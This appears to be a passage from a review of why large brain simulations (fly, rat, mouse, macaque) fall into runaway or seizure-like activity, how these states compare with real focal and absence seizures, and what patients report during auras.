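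The choice of odor hardly mattered because the activity sustained itself. When the network started from silence and received no input, no Kenyon cells fired. Receptor neurons firing at just 5 spikes per second activated two thirds of the Kenyon cells, and 67% were still active after the input stopped. This identifiable circuit was therefore bistable, able to remain either silent or active without input.

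The loop that sustains the activity lies one step earlier, in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons excite the lobe's local neurons, and 105 of the 429 local neurons excite the projection neurons back. These 105 cells release acetylcholine, an excitatory transmitter in the fly brain. They have a median of 3,029 output synapses, compared with 456 for the local neurons that release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. In a living fly, cells of this kind excite projection neurons largely through electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells, and inhibition outweighs excitation between the lobe's odor channels. The connectome does not include electrical synapses, so the model omits the main way these cells act. It also treats their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation.

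Minnick and colleagues weakened the output of these cells in steps. At half strength, an odor activated 43% of the Kenyon cells, at a quarter 15%, and at 0.15 of full strength 6.1%, which is within the fly's range. They had decided before the test to adopt the largest value that gave between 3 and 15% and kept the two odors reasonably distinct, so they did not pick 0.15 after seeing which value produced the best behavior. The change also ended the persistence:

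| Firing of receptor neurons | Kenyon cells active, wiring as read | Kenyon cells active, one class of synapse scaled to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spikes per second | 68% | 8.2% |
| 120 spikes per second | 77% | 68% |
| None, after the input has stopped | 67% | 4.2% |

Strong input to all the receptor neurons still activates most Kenyon cells in the repaired network, but now the activity dies down afterward.

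Another test supports the idea that a loop was responsible. Silencing the three types of excitatory local neuron with the most output synapses lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 25%, whereas adding up the effects of silencing each type alone predicted 46%. Silencing all eleven types lowered it to 3%, compared with a predicted 40%. If the effects simply added up, the predictions should have been about right. In a loop, each type helps sustain the others, so removing one does little until the remaining feedback is too weak to keep the activity going.

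#### Predicted signs

Software determines whether each connection in the fly model excites or inhibits by predicting the sending neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses in microscope images. Minnick and colleagues checked these predictions for the 60,448 neurons whose transmitter had been verified. The software mistook excitatory for inhibitory, or the reverse, in 2,732 of them. These neurons account for 1.5% of all synapses and are mostly in the part of the brain that handles vision.

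One of those errors affected the APL neurons, a pair of large cells that inhibit Kenyon cells in the living fly and so keep their response to odors sparse. The software predicted that APL neurons release acetylcholine, so in the model they excite Kenyon cells instead, through almost 23,000 synapses. Making both cells inhibitory lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%. Correcting every other verified sign as well, for thousands of cells, left the share at 42%, still above the normal range.

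Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, found a similar problem in a model of 139,248 neurons from another fly. When Asis left the connections from 44 excitatory local neurons as ordinary chemical synapses, eight different odors activated almost the same set of projection neurons, with an average overlap of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the 44 cells inhibitory reduced the overlap to 0.06, but then only 0.7% of Kenyon cells responded, too few to tell odors apart. Asis therefore made the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells eight times as strong.

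Asis only reversed synapses, while Minnick and colleagues only weakened one class of synapse. Both changes separated the odors, but they can't both describe these cells correctly, and both models leave out the electrical synapses. A change that stops abnormal activity may still misrepresent the biology.

#### A fault that behavior did not reveal

Minnick and colleagues put the unrepaired network in a simulated body, and the simulated fly found its way around walls to 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. Its behavior did not reveal that part of its brain was stuck, with 77% of the neurons in its mushroom body active in a recorded run. But the task required little of the network. A fixed rule outside the network used the difference in odor between left and right to choose which way to turn, and the network supplied only the strength of the attraction.

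The fault became apparent when the fly had to learn. Punishment signals paired with an odor made the fly avoid that odor, as they should, but punishment signals alone had almost the same effect. The Kenyon cells were firing in both cases, so the learning rule could not connect the punishment with the odor. In the repaired network, flies learned to avoid the odor only when the punishment came with it.

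The excitation also stayed fairly local. A 60-millisecond pulse of odor made about 6,800 neurons fire, only 4% of the network. Other inputs cause even less activity in fly models of this type. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran one on chips designed to imitate neurons. When they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing cells, activity was mostly confined to a few hundred of the roughly 140,000 neurons. In a separate test of how the system scales, the researchers made the synapses negligibly weak to guard against runaway excitation.

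### Rat: bursts just above a critical calcium level

The state that looks most like a seizure comes from a much smaller but more detailed model. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated a piece of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, with 31,346 neurons in their natural branching shapes and about 36 million synapses. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues used it in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019) to test how reliably neurons respond to the same stimulus.

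A single setting in the model, the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the cells, could shift the balance of excitation and inhibition. Calcium makes a spike arriving at a synapse more likely to release transmitter, but it affects some connections more than others. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), which describes a rebuild of the model in different software, reports this difference. The chance of release rises steeply with calcium at connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, and more gradually at connections from pyramidal cells to inhibitory neurons that act near the cell body. Extra calcium therefore strengthens the excitatory loops faster than it strengthens one of the main sources of inhibition that limit them.

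At a calcium concentration of 1.25 millimoles per liter (mM), the neurons in Nolte and colleagues' simulations fired out of step with one another, much as they do in a living animal. Slightly above that level, the circuit switched to synchronous bursts that either involved the whole network or did not occur at all. The switch was abrupt even though the ratio of synaptic excitation to inhibition rose only gradually across the eight calcium levels they tested. The circuit was best at distinguishing between stimuli at 1.25 mM, and it lost this ability both in the bursting state and at much lower calcium levels.

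Borges and colleagues reproduced the bursts. With synapses of fixed strength, their network averaged about one spike per second and did not burst. When they let synapses change from moment to moment with use, as real ones do, synchronous bursts appeared about once a second. Each began in layer 5 and reached the rest of the model within 100 milliseconds. Most excitatory synapses between the model's pyramidal cells weaken after a spike and need more than half a second to recover, which may help set the rhythm. Connecting the simulated cortex to a model of the thalamus, which relays most sensory input, sped the rhythm up to about six bursts per second and synchronized the two structures.

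With the thalamus attached, every type of cortical neuron in the model fired at an average rate within the normal range, even though the neurons were all firing in step. When Borges and colleagues lowered the calcium concentration from 2.0 to 1.2 mM and reduced the probability of transmitter release to match, the neurons stopped firing together.

The higher calcium level is typical of experiments on brain slices in a dish, and the lower one of the living brain, so these bursts are not purely a modeling error. Problems arise when modelers combine the two conditions, because most detailed measurements of synapses come from slices. For one common connection between layer 5 pyramidal cells, Nolte and colleagues cite a release probability of about 50% in slices and an estimate of about 10% in the living animal. Using the slice value in a model of a living brain would make that connection about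 five times as effective as it should be.

Another difficulty is that a model this small lacks nearly all of the input that cortex normally receives from elsewhere, as well as the neuromodulators that adjust it. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* describes the usual substitute in this model, a noisy electrical current into every neuron that is strong enough to bring it to its firing threshold. The state at 1.25 mM is therefore stable under that artificial current, but it might not be stable with real input.

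### Mouse: from hand tuning to a stable start

Researchers often prevent runaway activity while building a model, so it leaves little trace in the published results. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the layer of mouse visual cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, with 45,000 neurons, 10,000 of which have detailed shapes. After setting everything else from data, the team adjusted the strengths of the recurrent connections by hand, scaling all connections of one type together. They guided the adjustments with two half-second simulations, one with a moving striped pattern and one with a blank gray screen. They aimed to match the firing rates of real mice "while avoiding synchronous epileptic-like activity". Some plausible-looking strengths probably did produce such activity, since the team had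 to avoid it.

The hand-tuned connection strengths fell within the range of laboratory measurements, and the model reproduced many responses to images and films not used in the tuning. Arkhipov and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of strengths might have worked as well, so avoiding seizure-like activity rules out some combinations but does not identify the right one.

A newer model from Arkhipov's group was stable before any tuning. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built ten versions of a simulated network of about 67,000 neurons across all layers of the mouse's primary visual cortex. They took the connection patterns from electron microscopy and the synaptic strengths from recordings of connected neurons, separately for each pair of cell types where they could.

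They were also too quiet. An automatic training procedure then adjusted the recurrent connections and the background input until the firing rates resembled those of real mice. On Ito and colleagues' similarity score, the match for spontaneous firing rose from 0.21 to 0.80, and the match for responses to moving patterns rose from 0.21 to 0.70. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the network never ran away. This is more impressive than a stable start alone, because the macaque model was also stable at low rates but became unstable when the team tried to raise them.

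Ito and colleagues credit the stability to the biological data as a whole, so it's hard to say which part mattered most. One candidate is a rule that gives weaker synapses to neurons with more inputs. Without it, the best-connected neurons would receive far more excitation than the rest, much as the largest clusters did in Chakraborty and Morrison's simulations. The training procedure could also change each connection separately, unlike the simple increase in drive in the macaque model, and it scored the network on synchrony as well as firing rates. Excitation could therefore rise without one loop dominating the activity.

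The result covers only one region, though, and the longest stimuli in the main tests lasted two seconds. The worst loop in the macaque model ran between two areas, so a model of one area cannot contain a loop like that.

#### The whole mouse cortex, and human scale

The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation that does include connections between areas. The university's scientists and Arkhipov's group used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole mouse cortex, with more than nine million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The neurons have detailed branching shapes, and the program calculates the voltage in many compartments of each one.

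One purpose of the model, according to the announcement, is to study how epileptic seizures spread through the brain and to try out treatments before testing them on living tissue. The Allen Institute, the Seattle research nonprofit where Arkhipov works, gives the same purpose in its own statement, along with a long-term plan to model whole brains, eventually including human ones. Arkhipov calls the work a technical milestone. The accompanying video shows the activity of a cortex at rest, and simulating seizures was a proposed use of the model at the time of the announcement.

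Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating as many neurons as a human brain has. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, and they too hope to use it to study brain disorders. But its wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows the brain's regions and the large fiber bundles between them but not individual synapses. To save memory, the program generates the synapses from a repeatable formula when it needs them. The model therefore contains far less information about the strength of particular loops than the fly models do, although it has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons.

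### Which errors tip a model over

The strongest evidence concerns wrong synaptic weights. In the macaque, fly and rat models, researchers moved the network between normal and abnormal activity by changing little besides the strength or number of connections. Sometimes a small change was enough if it was in the right place. In the macaque model, weakening one loop between two areas produced much of the shift, and in the fly model, one class of local neuron caused most of the excess activity.

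A wrong sign does more damage than a missing connection of the same strength, because it removes inhibition and adds an equal amount of excitation. The fly results suggest that most sign errors are harmless if they fall outside the important loops. Still, modelers have to choose a sign when they don't know it, and their usual choices tend to favor excitation. Minnick and colleagues counted the 7,213 neurons with no predicted transmitter as excitatory. Those neurons have so few synapses that the choice probably made little difference, but it could matter in a less complete connectome.

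Missing input makes a network quieter, but the random spikes or steady current that modelers substitute for it can cause runaway activity. These substitutes stay the same however active the network becomes, whereas real input comes from other circuits that may respond to the change by reducing their own activity. A crude substitute can also drown out normal signals without causing runaway activity. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron in the simulated fly brain random input at 2 spikes per second, the response to sugar became too weak to pass their test. At 20 spikes per second, only one of the pathways they tested with this random input still worked.

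The evidence that missing neuromodulation contributes to runaway activity is weaker, because none of these studies removed or restored it by itself. Neuromodulators can change excitatory and inhibitory synapses by different amounts, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that a brain could use them to adjust the balance between excitation and inhibition for different tasks. Most models set this balance once and leave it fixed. The fly model treats dopamine, serotonin and related transmitters as ordinary fast excitation, so signals that should slowly change how a circuit behaves instead push neurons toward firing.

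| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Fly local neurons at full chemical strength | Activity that outlasts the odor |
| Wrong sign | APL neurons excite Kenyon cells | 68% of Kenyon cells active instead of 42% |
| Missing input, with a crude substitute | Extra random drive to macaque layers 5 and 6 | Firing near the maximum rate |
| Missing modulation | Injected current in the rat model | Possible loss of control over the balance; no direct test |

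Runaway activity is common partly because normal brain activity seems to lie close to it. Schuecker and colleagues concluded that their macaque network operates near an instability, and the rat circuit distinguished stimuli best just short of synchronous bursting. If real cortex works in the same narrow range, modelers can't prevent runaway activity by keeping every network far from instability, because some networks would then be too quiet or respond poorly. Small errors that would not matter in a sluggish network can then push a realistic one into runaway activity.

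Runaway activity is not inevitable, since living brains avoid it most of the time and the mouse model reached realistic firing rates without it. Good measurements help prevent it, and so does adjusting many connections together instead of increasing a single input. The repaired macaque and fly models show that stabilizing a network may require changing only a few of its loops.

An emulation would therefore be at greatest risk while its builders were still working on it. They would be raising the input to regions that seemed too quiet, replacing estimated synapses with measured ones, and connecting parts that had only run separately. Any of these steps could push the network over an unknown threshold and into a high-activity state, even if it had run well in the previous test.

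## How seizures spread and stop, in tissue and in models

The average firing rate in the cortex can stay almost the same during a seizure. In *Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex*, Sere, Nagy and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 neurons in awake rats and mice with inherited absence epilepsy. The neurons averaged 6.6 spikes per second between seizures and 6.8 during them. During seizures, 22 neurons fired more, 17 fired less and 13 showed no significant change. The seizures appeared as a strong rhythm of 6 to 8 cycles per second in the electrical signal around the cells.

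A sharp rise in firing in parts of the brain is only one stage of a focal seizure, which also spreads at typical speeds, changes rhythm and stops on its own. A network whose firing just grows out of control may do none of these things.

### The course of a focal seizure

Surgeons sometimes implant a grid of 96 fine electrodes, 4 millimeters on a side, in the cortex of people awaiting epilepsy surgery. *The ictal wavefront is the spatiotemporal source of discharges* (Smith, Liou and colleagues, 2016) analyzes recordings from five such patients. The seizure passed through the tissue under the grid in three patients and stayed outside it in the other two.

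A seizing patch of cortex excites its surroundings, including the inhibitory cells there, which for a while keep their neighbors from seizing too. When this inhibition fails at the edge of the patch, the neurons there start firing intensely and out of step with one another. They form a band less than 2 millimeters wide, called the ictal wavefront, which moves outward as inhibition fails farther on. *A model for focal seizure onset, propagation, evolution, and progression* (Liou, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports an average wavefront speed of 0.83 millimeters per second.

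The wavefront leaves behind a region called the core, where the steady (tonic) firing gives way to bursts separated by near silence (clonic firing). Each burst crosses the cortex as a wave at around 26 centimeters per second, covering a centimeter in about 40 milliseconds, while the wavefront took 12 seconds to travel the same distance. Smith and colleagues inferred from the direction of these waves that they came from the wavefront. The waves traveled in the same direction as the wavefront before it reached the grid, and in the opposite direction, back into the core, after it had passed. The wavefront may not be the source in every patient, since Proix, Jirsa and colleagues (2018) report in *Predicting the spatiotemporal diversity of seizure propagation and termination* that the source stays in one place in some seizures.

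The penumbra is the region outside the wavefront, where the EEG shows the seizure's rhythm but most neurons have not joined in. According to *Single unit action potentials in humans and the effect of seizure activity*, average firing there rises only slightly, and some neurons fire much less than usual. The border between core and penumbra is less than a millimeter wide, but *Mapping Epileptic Activity* notes that doctors cannot tell the two regions apart by looking at an EEG recorded inside the skull.

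The core can affect the EEG far away. In *Cross-scale effects of neural interactions during human neocortical seizure activity*, Eissa, Dijkstra and colleagues (2017) studied eight seizures in four patients and found that spikes in the core, but not in the penumbra, were synchronized with rhythms up to 10 centimeters away. The shape of the signals suggested that inhibition had failed in the core but still worked a few centimeters away, although this interpretation depends on assumptions about how currents in the cortex produce the recorded voltages. An EEG-like signal computed for a whole region of a simulated brain could therefore look like a seizure while most of the region's neurons behave almost normally.

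In Smith and colleagues' recordings, the final phase of the seizure lasted about 17 seconds. The gaps between bursts grew longer and less regular before the bursts stopped abruptly and almost simultaneously at all the electrodes. Meanwhile, the slow electrical waves became more synchronized across the cortex, but the spikes within each burst in the core became less synchronized. Peak firing in the core rose toward the end in these recordings but fell in a patient whom Liou and colleagues examined, so firing rate is a poor guide to how close a seizure is to ending.

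### How inhibition fails

Inhibition can fail while the inhibitory cells are still firing. The transmitter GABA normally quiets a neuron by opening channels that let in chloride, which carries a negative charge. If chloride enters faster than the cell can pump it out, each further opening has less effect. Liou and colleagues calculate the voltage toward which these channels pull the cell as

$$E_{Cl} = -26.7\,\ln\frac{[Cl]_{out}}{[Cl]_{in}}\ \text{mV}$$

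With their chloride concentrations of 110 mM outside the cell and 6 mM inside, $E_{Cl}$ is −78 millivolts, well below the model neuron's resting voltage of −58. If the inside concentration roughly doubles, to 12.5 mM, $E_{Cl}$ reaches −58, and GABA can no longer lower the voltage of a resting cell. At higher inside concentrations, GABA raises the resting cell's voltage.

The inhibitory cells can also stop firing because of depolarization block. A neuron's spikes depend on sodium channels that open when the voltage rises, then inactivate, and cannot reopen until the voltage falls. If strong input keeps the voltage high, too few channels recover and the cell stops firing, even though its input is still strong. *Unblock the Block! Preventing Inhibitory Failure to Maintain Inhibitory Restraint* (Lignani, 2022) discusses an experiment on this process in the fast-firing inhibitory cells that normally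 hold a seizure back.

Proskurina, Ergina and Zaitsev (2025), in *Interneuron-Driven Ictogenesis in the 4-Aminopyridine Model*, recorded the sequence in slices of mouse brain treated with a drug that causes seizure-like activity. Inhibitory cells fired at up to 71 spikes per second and then went into depolarization block for an average of 51 seconds. About 1.1 seconds after the block began, the excitatory cells started firing at around 18 spikes per second, and they continued for 42 seconds. The researchers saw this order in all 15 pairs of cells, and longer blocks went with longer seizure-like events. The drug blocks potassium channels that these inhibitory cells need to recover between spikes, so it may make depolarization block more common than it is in people with epilepsy. There is some evidence from humans, though, as *Interaction between synaptic inhibition and glial-potassium dynamics*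 cites recordings in which the spikes of inhibitory cells shrank before the cells went quiet, as would be expected in a growing block.

Potassium makes the seizure worse. Neurons release it when they fire, and as it builds up outside the cells, it raises the voltage of nearby cells. In the mouse slices, potassium rose fastest after the inhibitory cells had gone into block, usually just before the excitatory cells started firing.

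Proskurina and colleagues doubt that chloride starts seizures, because most excitatory cells stayed silent while inhibitory cells fired hardest, which is when chloride should have been building up. But their recording method held the chloride balance of the recorded cells steady, so this is a weak test. Chloride, potassium and depolarization block could all contribute to the same seizure.

Inhibitory synapses can also weaken with use. Hall and Kuhlmann (2013), in *Mechanisms of Seizure Propagation in 2-Dimensional Centre-Surround Recurrent Networks*, simulated a 2-millimeter square of cortex with 3,125 integrate-and-fire neurons. When inhibitory synapses weakened faster than excitatory ones, activity advanced slowly and in steps, because inhibition had to fail in each new area first. When they blocked inhibition everywhere from the start, activity spread much faster. Similarly, in experiments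 on brain slices, activity spreads at about 0.1 to 10 millimeters per second when inhibition is initially intact and at up to 100 when it is blocked. Slow spread is therefore a sign that inhibition worked at first and then failed. In a simulated brain whose inhibition is too weak from the start, activity should spread quickly.

#### Inhibition that holds

In some places inhibition keeps working during a seizure. *A Model for the Propagation of Seizure Activity in Normal Brain Tissue* (Depannemaecker, Carlu and colleagues, 2022) shows three seizures from one patient in which the inhibitory cells fired at a high, steady rate and the excitatory cells nearly fell silent. The researchers suggest that this tissue was holding back a seizure that had started elsewhere.

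To see what determines whether a seizure spreads, the researchers sent a seizure-like burst of input into simulated networks of 10,000 neurons. In some runs, only the inhibitory cells responded strongly, and the burst went no further. In others, firing in the same network jumped to about 200 spikes per second per neuron, the maximum possible when a neuron needs 5 milliseconds to recover after each spike. The two kinds of run differed only in the random timing of the incoming spikes.

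These were integrate-and-fire neurons. When Depannemaecker and colleagues used neurons with explicit sodium and potassium channels, the response grew gradually with the input instead of jumping. Integrate-and-fire neurons have no sodium channels to inactivate, so strong input drives them to their maximum rate instead of into depolarization block. The saturated state in large brain models is thus partly a result of using neurons that lack sodium channels.

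### Why a seizure stops

*A taxonomy of seizure dynamotypes* argues that a slow process changes over the course of a seizure and eventually ends it. A bistable network could also drop out of its high state by chance, but the paper argues that the statistics of how long seizures last better fit a more regular process.

Adding one such process to the single excitatory population described earlier is enough to stop its runaway. Let $z$ be a slow variable that builds up with firing and reduces the population's input:

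$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F(wr + I - z), \qquad \tau_z \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + b\,r$$

With $w = 1$ and $I = 15$ as before, $b = 0.5$ and $\tau_z = 10$ seconds, a push past the threshold sends the rate to nearly 100 spikes per second, and $z$ starts climbing toward 50. The high state can exist only while the net input, $I - z$, is above about −18.1, so the rate collapses when $z$ reaches 33.1, after a little over 11 seconds. Eight seconds later $z$ has fallen only to 15, and starting another runaway would need a push roughly twice as large as the first one needed. If $b$ is 0.3 instead, $z$ levels off at about 29 and the runaway never ends.

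In a real brain, several processes could act as $z$. In adaptation, neurons that have fired a lot open potassium channels, which makes them less excitable. Excitatory synapses run short of transmitter. Chloride pumps catch up and restore inhibition. Liou and colleagues add that a lack of oxygen during a severe seizure may quiet excitatory cells throughout the brain. These processes take seconds or longer. A model that leaves them out to save computing time may run well under normal conditions but be unable to end runaway activity.

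### Models built to have seizures

Liou and colleagues' model simulates a sheet of cortex in which excitation reaches close neighbors and most inhibition reaches slightly farther. One sixth of the inhibition acts equally on the whole sheet. The model does not seize spontaneously, but injecting current into a small patch for 3 seconds can start a seizure.

Inhibition from the seizing patch loads the neurons just outside it with chloride until the inhibition fails and the neurons start firing steadily. That firing opens slow potassium channels, which break it up into bursts. The chloride and potassium processes both have time constants of 5 seconds. As the seizure spreads, sheet-wide inhibition grows, and the wavefront slows and dies out. The remaining bursts become weaker and less frequent, then stop.

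Small changes in these slow processes can determine whether a seizure starts and how far it spreads. When the time constant for clearing chloride was 3 seconds or less, the researchers could not start a seizure. At 6 seconds or more, the seizure continued until it reached the edge of the sheet. After they added random input, three of ten simulated seizures never stopped, because waves of firing began to circle in spirals. The researchers regard this as the model's version of status epilepticus, a seizure that does not end on its own. They could end it with a brief pulse strong enough to activate the whole sheet at once.

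In a model whose synapses changed with use, a single provoked seizure strengthened the connections leading toward its center. Previously harmless background input could then set off new seizures from the same spot. An emulation that learns might likewise become more prone to seizures after its first one.

The model reproduces the course of a focal seizure well, but the evidence for its mechanisms is limited. The recordings used to test it came from four seizures in two patients, chosen because the electrodes lay in the core. The sheet-wide inhibition that ends the model's seizures rests mostly on animal experiments. When the researchers replaced chloride with an abstract variable that weakens inhibition after heavy use, all the same stages appeared, so reproducing the stages does not establish their cause.

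#### The Epileptor

The Epileptor is a model with no neurons at all. It uses five equations to describe the electrical activity of an entire brain region. With the standard values that El Houssaini, Bernard and Jirsa (2020), in *The Epileptor Model*, give, they are

$$\dot{x}_1 = y_1 - f_1(x_1, x_2, z) - z + 3.1$$
$$\dot{y}_1 = 1 - 5x_1^2 - y_1$$
$$\dot{x}_2 = -y_2 + x_2 - x_2^3 + 0.45 + 0.002\,g(x_1) - 0.3\,(z - 3.5)$$
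$$\dot{y}_2 = \frac{-y_2 + f_2(x_2)}{10}$$
$$\dot{z} = 0.00035\,[\,4(x_1 - x_0) - z\,]$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The variables $x_1$ and $y_1$ produce fast discharges, and $x_2$ and $y_2$ produce larger, slower spike-and-wave shapes. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are nonlinear, which allows these rhythms, and $g$ is a running total of $x_1$ in which older values count for less. The last equation holds when $z$ is zero or more, and El Houssaini and colleagues add a correction for negative values.

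The slow variable $z$ starts and stops the seizures. During a seizure, $x_1$ is high on average, so $z$ rises. Because $z$ lowers $x_1$ in the first equation, this rise eventually makes the fast rhythm impossible. Then $x_1$ drops, and $z$ falls until the resting state disappears and another seizure begins. Toward the end of a seizure, each cycle of the rhythm passes closer to an unstable balance point and stays near it longer, so the discharges slow down before they stop. This kind of ending is called a homoclinic bifurcation.

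The constant $x_0$ sets how prone the region is to seizures. Seizures recur at −1.6, and activity stays normal at −2.5. El Houssaini and colleagues also found that normal and pathological activity can coexist under the same settings. The coexisting states include ones they compare to depolarization block and drug-resistant status epilepticus.

The equations do not determine what $z$ is. *The distribution and heterogeneity of excitability in focal epileptic network* links it to ion levels, energy supply and oxygen outside the cells. Leaving $z$ undefined is useful for predicting how seizures travel between regions, since the predictions do not depend on one mechanism. *Degeneracy in epilepsy* describes a scheme that sorts most seizures into 16 types by how they start and stop, and reports that similar patterns occur in people, mice and zebrafish, probably through different mechanisms.

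The Epileptor reproduces a seizure's electrical trace but not the cells that generate it. It simulates a seizure rather than emulating a seizing brain, so its resemblance to a patient's EEG is weak evidence that anything in it could feel what the patient feels.

#### Detailed cells in a mouse brain

Hater, Courson and colleagues (2025), in *Arbor-TVB*, combined the two approaches, linking Arbor, a program that simulates individual cells, to The Virtual Brain, which represents each region by its average activity. Their model cell can be healthy or pathological depending on the potassium concentration in the fluid that surrounds it:

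| Potassium (mM) | Behavior of the model cell |
|---|---|
| 4 | Rest |
| 9.5 | Steady spiking |
| 12.5 | Bursting |
| 17 | Seizure-like events |
| 17.5 | Sustained seizure activity |
| 22.5 | Depolarization block |

In one test, 80% of the cells were at 9.5 mM and 20% at 17 mM. The cells were unconnected for 5 seconds, and each kept its own pattern. Hater and colleagues then connected every cell to every other, and the whole network immediately took on the pathological rhythm. The network seems to have had only five cells, since they describe it as driven by a single pathological cell, and that cell would be 20% of the total. This full connectivity also makes recruitment easier than it would be in cortex, and they leave the effect of the balance between excitation and inhibition for later work.

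In a separate whole-brain experiment, Hater and colleagues replaced one part of the hippocampus in a 98-region mouse brain model with a network of up to 10,000 detailed cells, all of them pathological. They detected seizures in other regions within 25 milliseconds. However, they counted a 5% rise in a region's average activity as a seizure, and most of the changes were small. Such a fast, weak effect on distant regions is closer to activity in the penumbra than to the slow recruitment of a core. The experiment shows that the two programs can work together, but it doesn't show that a small group of pathological cells can recruit the rest of the brain into a seizure.

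### The rhythm of absence seizures

The rhythm of an absence seizure depends on loops between the cortex and the thalamus, and the seizure has no slow wavefront. On the EEG, each cycle is a sharp spike, when many neurons tend to fire, followed by a slow wave, when most are quiet. The rhythm runs at about 3 cycles per second in people and at 6 to 8 in the rodents that Sere and colleagues studied.

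Of those neurons, the ones that fired most between seizures also mostly fired most during them, and their firing rates changed least. Some excitatory cells fired faster during seizures and others slower, as did inhibitory cells. Sere and colleagues conclude that the seizure adjusts an existing pattern of activity rather than replacing it with chaos. Their sample of 52 neurons came from two small areas of cortex, so other areas may behave differently.

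Among the accidental states in large brain models, the bursts in the simulated rat cortex connected to a thalamus come closest to this, because average firing rates stayed normal. But the neurons showed none of the variety that Sere and colleagues found, and the bursts could not stop on their own.

### Which simulated states resemble a seizure

The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | Saturated network | Synchronously bursting network | Focal seizure | Absence seizure |
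|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Close to the limit set by recovery time, often 200–500 spikes per second | Can average a normal rate | High in the wavefront and in bursts; about 18 per second for excitatory cells in mouse slices | Average unchanged in rodents |
| Synchrony | Varies; neurons may simply fire at even intervals | Nearly all cells together | Low in the wavefront, high in the core, lower near the end | Strong shared rhythm, but cells differ |
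| Spread | Nearly the whole network, with no slow front | Whole model in about 100 milliseconds | Under 1 millimeter per second, with fast waves behind the front | Both hemispheres, rapidly |
| Duration | Unlimited | Short bursts in an unlimited series | Usually seconds to minutes | Usually seconds |
| Ending | Only if input or settings change | Only if input or settings change | Bursts slow, then stop together | Stops abruptly by itself |
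| Recovery | None built in | A second or less between bursts | Often minutes or longer | Almost immediate |

We can learn very little about a saturated network from clinical evidence, because no patient has ever been in that state. If modelers gave a saturated network realistic sodium channels, much of it might go into depolarization block. It could then resemble spreading depression more than a seizure. Spreading depression is a slow wave of depolarization block that occurs in migraine and some seizures and shuts down activity as it passes.

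The speed at which a simulated seizure spreads does not by itself rule out comparing it to a real one. Wang, Trevelyan and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms underlying different onset patterns of focal seizures*, simulated a sheet of cortex in which a local seizure spread slowly if the surrounding tissue had only one stable state, but took over the whole sheet within 0.8 seconds if the tissue had two. Both patterns resembled the start of seizures that doctors record in patients. The model does not reproduce how seizures end, so it supports a comparison only with their beginning.

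Synchronous bursting in a simulated brain is only partly comparable to human seizures. Evidence from absence seizures is relevant if the bursts involve both cortex and thalamus, have a similar rhythm, and leave some variation in how individual neurons fire. Accounts of focal seizures are a poor guide because they come from people whose seizures spared much of the brain, whereas a network in which every cell bursts together has no spared region.

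Clinical evidence applies best to a simulated state that starts in one place, spreads slowly as inhibition fails, leaves the surrounding regions working, and then slows and stops. *On Seizure Dynamics and Propagation* (Bernard, Jirsa and colleagues, 2014) points out that any healthy brain will seize if forced to, for example by an electric shock, so the source brain need not have had epilepsy. But the emulation would need synapses that weaken with use, changing ion levels and neurons that can go into depolarization block, or mechanisms with the same effects. The large models that have accidentally developed runaway activity mostly lack these, so their high-activity states are a poor guide to how a more faithful emulation would seize.

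## Auras, fear and pleasure during seizures

While a seizure stays focal, much of the brain keeps working, and the person can often notice what is happening and describe it afterward. These descriptions are the best available evidence of how uncontrolled firing feels.

### What people notice

The aura reflects the first discharge of the seizure, according to *Emotional Seizure*, a page in the International League Against Epilepsy's online diagnostic guide. How it feels depends on which neurons the discharge reaches. It may be a flash of light, a voice, a bad smell or a rising sensation in the stomach. In a somatosensory aura, tingling or pain may spread from one part of the body to the next in the order the brain maps them, as Caprara, Ali and colleagues (2023) describe in *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy*. Some people have "forced thinking", in which the same intrusive thoughts keep returning.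 Others have déjà vu, the false sense of having lived through the present moment before.

An aura usually lasts from a few seconds to half a minute, and always less than two or three minutes, according to Picard (2023) in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*. *Migraine*, a review that compares migraine with epilepsy, mentions longer-lasting exceptions known as aura continua. Each patient's aura takes much the same form every time. It doesn't always show where the seizure began, because a discharge can start in tissue where it causes no symptoms and produce the aura only when it spreads to another region.

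Auras are probably undercounted, because patients and doctors often miss them unless movements follow. *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu* pools 11 studies and estimates that 22% of people with epilepsy have déjà vu (95% confidence interval 15 to 32%), though the results varied widely between studies. Déjà vu was most common in an inherited form of temporal lobe epilepsy and least common in epilepsy of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain.

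The figures for emotion vary even more. *Ictal Fear in Children* (Ugalde-Canitrot, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reports the result for Madrid children shown in the table below, and takes the figures for adults with temporal lobe epilepsy and for specialized centers from earlier work.

| Patients | What the researchers counted | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| People with epilepsy, 11 studies pooled | Déjà vu during seizures | 22% |
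| Adults with temporal lobe epilepsy | Unpleasant emotional auras | 15% |
| The same adults | Visible expressions of fear | 11% |
| Patients at specialized epilepsy centers | Ictal fear, vaguely defined in some studies | About 7–10.5% |
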